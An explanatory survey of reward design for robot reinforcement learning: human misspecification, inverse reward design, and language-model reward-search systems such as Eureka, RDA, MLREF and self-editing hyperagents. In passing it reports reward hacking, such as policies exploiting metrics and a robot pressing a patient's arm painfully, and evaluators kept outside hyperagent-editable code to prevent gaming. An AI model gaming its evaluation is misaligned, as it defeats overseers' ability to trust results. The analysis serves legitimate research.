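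To check for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents on every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tested several and submitted one that worked in easy layouts. They used three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an abandoned reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger with DDQN and submitted one that gave 1,031. The test is demanding because the submitted reward has to come close to the best under all three algorithms, including any the participant never used.

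Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would do the wrong thing in some layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that participants graded states. About 83% of them reasoned roughly as follows: being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1; being both is worst, so it gets −1; the other two go somewhere in between. One participant's reward was:

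| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

As a list of grades this looks reasonable. But the learner adds the grades up over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the creature walks there, eats for five steps, gets thirsty and walks back. Ignoring discounting, the trip earns

9 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 − 9 × 1 = −1.3

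If the agent spends the same 23 steps drinking at the water, it earns 23 × 0.3 = 6.9, so the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. Lowering the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't fix this, because the penalty on the walk back is also too large. The trip would then earn −4, while staying put would earn 0.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the creature at the water. But that participant's own reward function gave 0.5 per step for this state, and with food and water in opposite corners, the creature's best policy was to stay at the water.

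These results all come from one small grid, where the task metric was known in advance. A robot's reward has more terms, and nobody can compute the best policy for it exactly, so the same mistake is probably at least as easy to make and harder to notice.

### A written reward as evidence

If even experts write rewards that work in some layouts and fail in others, a robot shouldn't take a written reward literally everywhere. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer tested the reward in certain environments and was fairly good at choosing one that worked there:

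probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces)

Here "true value" means value to the designer, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward the designer might have meant, given the one they wrote.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can cross a rug or go around it. Going around is worth 9 to the designer. Crossing is worth 10 if the designer doesn't mind and 5 if the designer does, and at first both are equally likely. If the test room has no rug, the designer's reward gives no evidence about rugs, so the odds stay even and a cautious robot would go around the first rug it meets. Suppose instead that the test room has a rug and the designer's reward leads the robot to cross it. With β = 1 and only these two behaviours to choose between, a designer who doesn't mind would write such a reward 73% of the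 time, and one who does mind 1.8% of the time, so the probability that crossing is fine rises to about 98%.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same model to make the designer's work easier. Designers normally look for one reward that works in every test environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. The method lets designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combines the rewards by treating each as evidence about a common goal.

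They compared this with the usual method in two studies, one on grids and one with a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Designing a reward for each environment separately took 51% less time on average. In new environments, the gap in value between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 70% smaller with the combined reward. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise the two methods did about equally well.

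In the grid study, participants saw the correct path and only had to find a reward that produced it, so they never had to work out what they wanted. The method also requires computing the best behaviour for many possible rewards. A motion planner can do this quickly, but reinforcement learning would require training a new policy for each reward.

### Handing the loop to a language model

Researchers automated the search for reward functions long before they could use language models. In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector used genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs. Language models have an advantage because their first attempts already look like rewards a person might write.

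Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern:

1. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's source code and writes several reward functions.
2. A program trains a policy with each.
3. The task metric picks the best policy.
4. The language model receives the winning code, along with a summary of how each reward term changed during training, and writes the next batch.

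The original Eureka experiments used GPT-4. The standard configuration generates 16 rewards in each of five rounds and trains a policy for each reward, or 80 policies in total. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

Training with several candidate rewards per round matters because their quality varies widely. When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reran Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight rewards in one round were valid code, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

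DrEureka followed in 2024 and was designed for real robots. It added safety instructions to the prompt, which made the rewards harder to exploit. It also extended the loop to domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics so that a policy doesn't depend on one exact version.

### Showing the model what happened

Eureka's summary consists of numbers, and very different failures can produce similar numbers. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds video. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks. After each round, the model examines images from the trained robot's attempts, scores each subtask and describes what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the reward.

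In one task, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands. It soon moved the package to the target every time, but did so by leaning its torso on the package. The model's report included the weak hand contact, and the next reward function multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of the hand that pressed less. Over the search, a score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with Eureka's 0.28 on the same task.

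The averages show the same pattern (the paper reports Eureka's success on the humanoid tasks only as slightly higher than RDA's):

| Source of the reward | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Follows instruction, tabletop | Success, 4 humanoid tasks | Follows instruction, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

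Both systems used the same language model and trained the same number of policies. When Lee and colleagues added RDA's components one at a time on two tasks, the visual analysis made the largest difference. But GPT-4.1 assigned the scores for following the instruction, and because it also worked from video, it may miss some of the same things as GPT-5.

### Keeping what worked

Eureka passes on only the best reward of each round, so it can lose a good term that appeared in a bad reward. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, counted 684 candidate rewards in tree-search runs on seven tasks for two robot hands. About 77% of them took a full training run each but neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Their system, ARBO, saves every reward, training curve and error message in files, which a language-model agent can search before it writes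 the next batch.

MLREF, from Liu and colleagues, keeps a pool of named reward terms and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them. The language model can add, delete or rewrite one term without changing the others. Each term's weight depends on both the model's judgement and how closely the term correlated with the task metric during training. If every reward in a round does much worse than the best so far, the program restores the previous pool.

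MLREF's average score was 25.2% above the best competitor's on the seven tasks that the paper groups as locomotion. On the ten manipulation tasks its average was 6.6% higher, although it came first on only two of them. Some individual tasks showed large differences in both directions. MLREF scored 0.90 and Eureka 0.44 on a kettle task, while MLREF scored 0.48 and Eureka 0.71 on a grasp-and-place task.

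### Changing the robot, or the search itself

*Debate2Create* (2026) searches for a robot body and a reward together. One language-model agent proposes changes to the body, such as longer legs. Another criticises them and writes rewards for the revised body. The system trains a policy in simulation for each combination of body and reward, and scores it by the robot's distance from its starting point, summed over all steps. Four language-model judges also comment on speed, stability, efficiency and novelty, but the score alone determines which combination wins.

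The headline results are a score 3.2 times the original on a four-legged "ant" and about nine times on a swimmer. Most of that comes from the body. Dividing the paper's scores by those of the original robot with its original reward gives:

| Robot | New reward only | New body only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.17 | 2.87 | 3.16 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| Hopper | 1.29 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
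| Swimmer | 0.98 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| Two-legged walker | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.36 |

The hopper's new body was worse than the old one under the original reward, but much better under the reward written for the new body. A reward can evidently suit a particular body as well as a particular algorithm.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the search program rewrite itself. A hyperagent is a program that uses a language model to perform tasks and can edit its own code, including the part that does the editing. In the robotics experiment, successive versions wrote rewards that trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. The researchers then asked the best version to write a reward for getting the robot's torso as high as possible, with no trial and error on this new task.

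The median score over five runs rose from 0.060 for the initial program to 0.372. Part of this gain came from writing rewards that ran and produced a useful policy, which most of the initial program's rewards did not. A more informative baseline is a reward that directly optimised torso height, which scored 0.348. An earlier system that people had customised for the task also scored 0.348, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' score. Its rewards often left the robot standing tall, which is a local optimum, while the hyperagents' rewards nearly always made it jump. There was only one test task, on the same robot.

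### A metric and a cheap simulator

All of these searches need a way to choose the best candidate. Eureka's original experiments used ready-made task metrics. *Debate2Create* calls an external task score the most important requirement for using its method elsewhere, and warns against letting the language model define success. Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator outside the code that a hyperagent can edit, partly to prevent it from gaming the evaluation.

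The search therefore solves the problem of optimisability, but task fidelity still depends on whoever wrote the metric. In the *Bird's-Eye View* experiments, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. In the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

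Using a vision-language model as the judge, as RDA does, removes the need for a written metric but reintroduces the errors of reward models. In the same experiments, RDA was less consistent on tasks where success is hard to see, such as bathing a patient.

The search also requires fast simulation. One *Debate2Create* search trains 80 policies and takes about 40 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues estimate that a single training run takes hours for some control tasks and that a full search takes hundreds of hours. On a real arm, testing 80 rewards would take 40 hours even with only 30 minutes of practice for each, and someone would have to reset the objects throughout. A designer without a good simulator can realistically compare only a handful of rewards.

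### Whether automated searches overfit

Language models seem to score states much as people do. RDA's first reward for plugging in a charger had seven terms for steps such as grasping the charger and bringing it close to the socket. These terms total up to 6.8 per step, and success adds 8. This works if the attempt continues after insertion, but if insertion ends the attempt, holding the charger just outside the socket for three steps can give 20.4, while inserting it gives at most 14.8.

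An automated search is more likely to catch a reward that leads to hovering than a person who judges rewards by how sensible they look, because a policy that hovers has a success rate of zero and won't be selected. But the search can catch only failures that occur in its tests. At least 11 of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners but invalid when they were in opposite corners. A search that tested only adjacent corners could easily pick one of these rewards.

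Choosing the highest-scoring reward also exaggerates its score. Suppose all 80 rewards in a search are equally good, with an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs. The best of the 80 scores will be about 74% by luck, and retraining with that reward will give 50% on average.

Training new policies from scratch with the winning reward is the obvious safeguard. Liu and colleagues trained five with each final reward, for almost seven times as long as during the search. On the three tasks where they tested simplified versions of MLREF, the complete system's best reward was still the best after retraining. The simplified versions often overfitted, picking rewards that did well during the search but less well after retraining. In *Debate2Create*, the ant's advantage hardly changed after retraining.

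RDA, MLREF and *Debate2Create* don't test whether their rewards overfit to one learning algorithm, a problem Booth and colleagues found. RDA trains every policy with SAC, and MLREF uses PPO for its final tests, as Eureka did. *Debate2Create* chooses SAC or PPO for each robot and uses it throughout. A simple test would be to train a policy on the winning reward with a different algorithm. *Debate2Create* does test its rewards on the original robot bodies, where four of five beat the original reward.

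### Baselines and budgets

These papers mostly compare their rewards with human-written ones and with Eureka, and both comparisons need care. A human designer's single attempt is compared with the best of dozens of candidates, which the search selects for the experiment's exact algorithm, training length and metric. A fairer human baseline would give a designer the same 80 training runs, or at least let a program tune the weights of the human reward.

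"Eureka" can also mean very different things:

| Experiment | Language model | Policies trained by the new method | Policies trained by its Eureka baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDA, tabletop | GPT-5 | 20 | 20 |
| RDA, humanoid | GPT-5 | 40 | 40 |
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81 | 80 |
| *Debate2Create* | GPT-5.2 | 80 | 80, with a fixed body |

At the other extreme, *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs its Eureka-style baseline with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but for only two rounds of two rewards each. This matches the training budget of the paper's own method, but four policies are a poor test of a search that normally trains 80.

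The choice of language model can matter more than the search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF kept only 41% of its performance on three tasks. In *Debate2Create*, a smaller version of GPT-5 eventually found ant robots about as good as GPT-5.2's, but nearly half of its candidates failed almost completely, compared with 16% of GPT-5.2's.

The size of a reported gain also depends on the comparison. Li and colleagues report that ARBO raised success on ten two-handed tasks by 29.9% relative to the average of the competing methods. The gain over the best of them would be smaller unless they all did equally well.

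*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is the most careful comparison so far. It rebuilt 14 published methods in one program and tested six of them with equal training budgets. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

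The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the highest return during training
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- choosing rewards by task success
- letting the model see the last four exchanges

They then improved RDA by trying 24 configurations on four tasks. The resulting method does not use the task metric during a search. Even so, over all 21 tasks it clearly outperformed RDA and ranked above the other published methods, except possibly REvolve. A version that selects winners using the benchmark's own reward ranked first, clearly ahead of REvolve. The ranking held when they excluded the tasks used for development.
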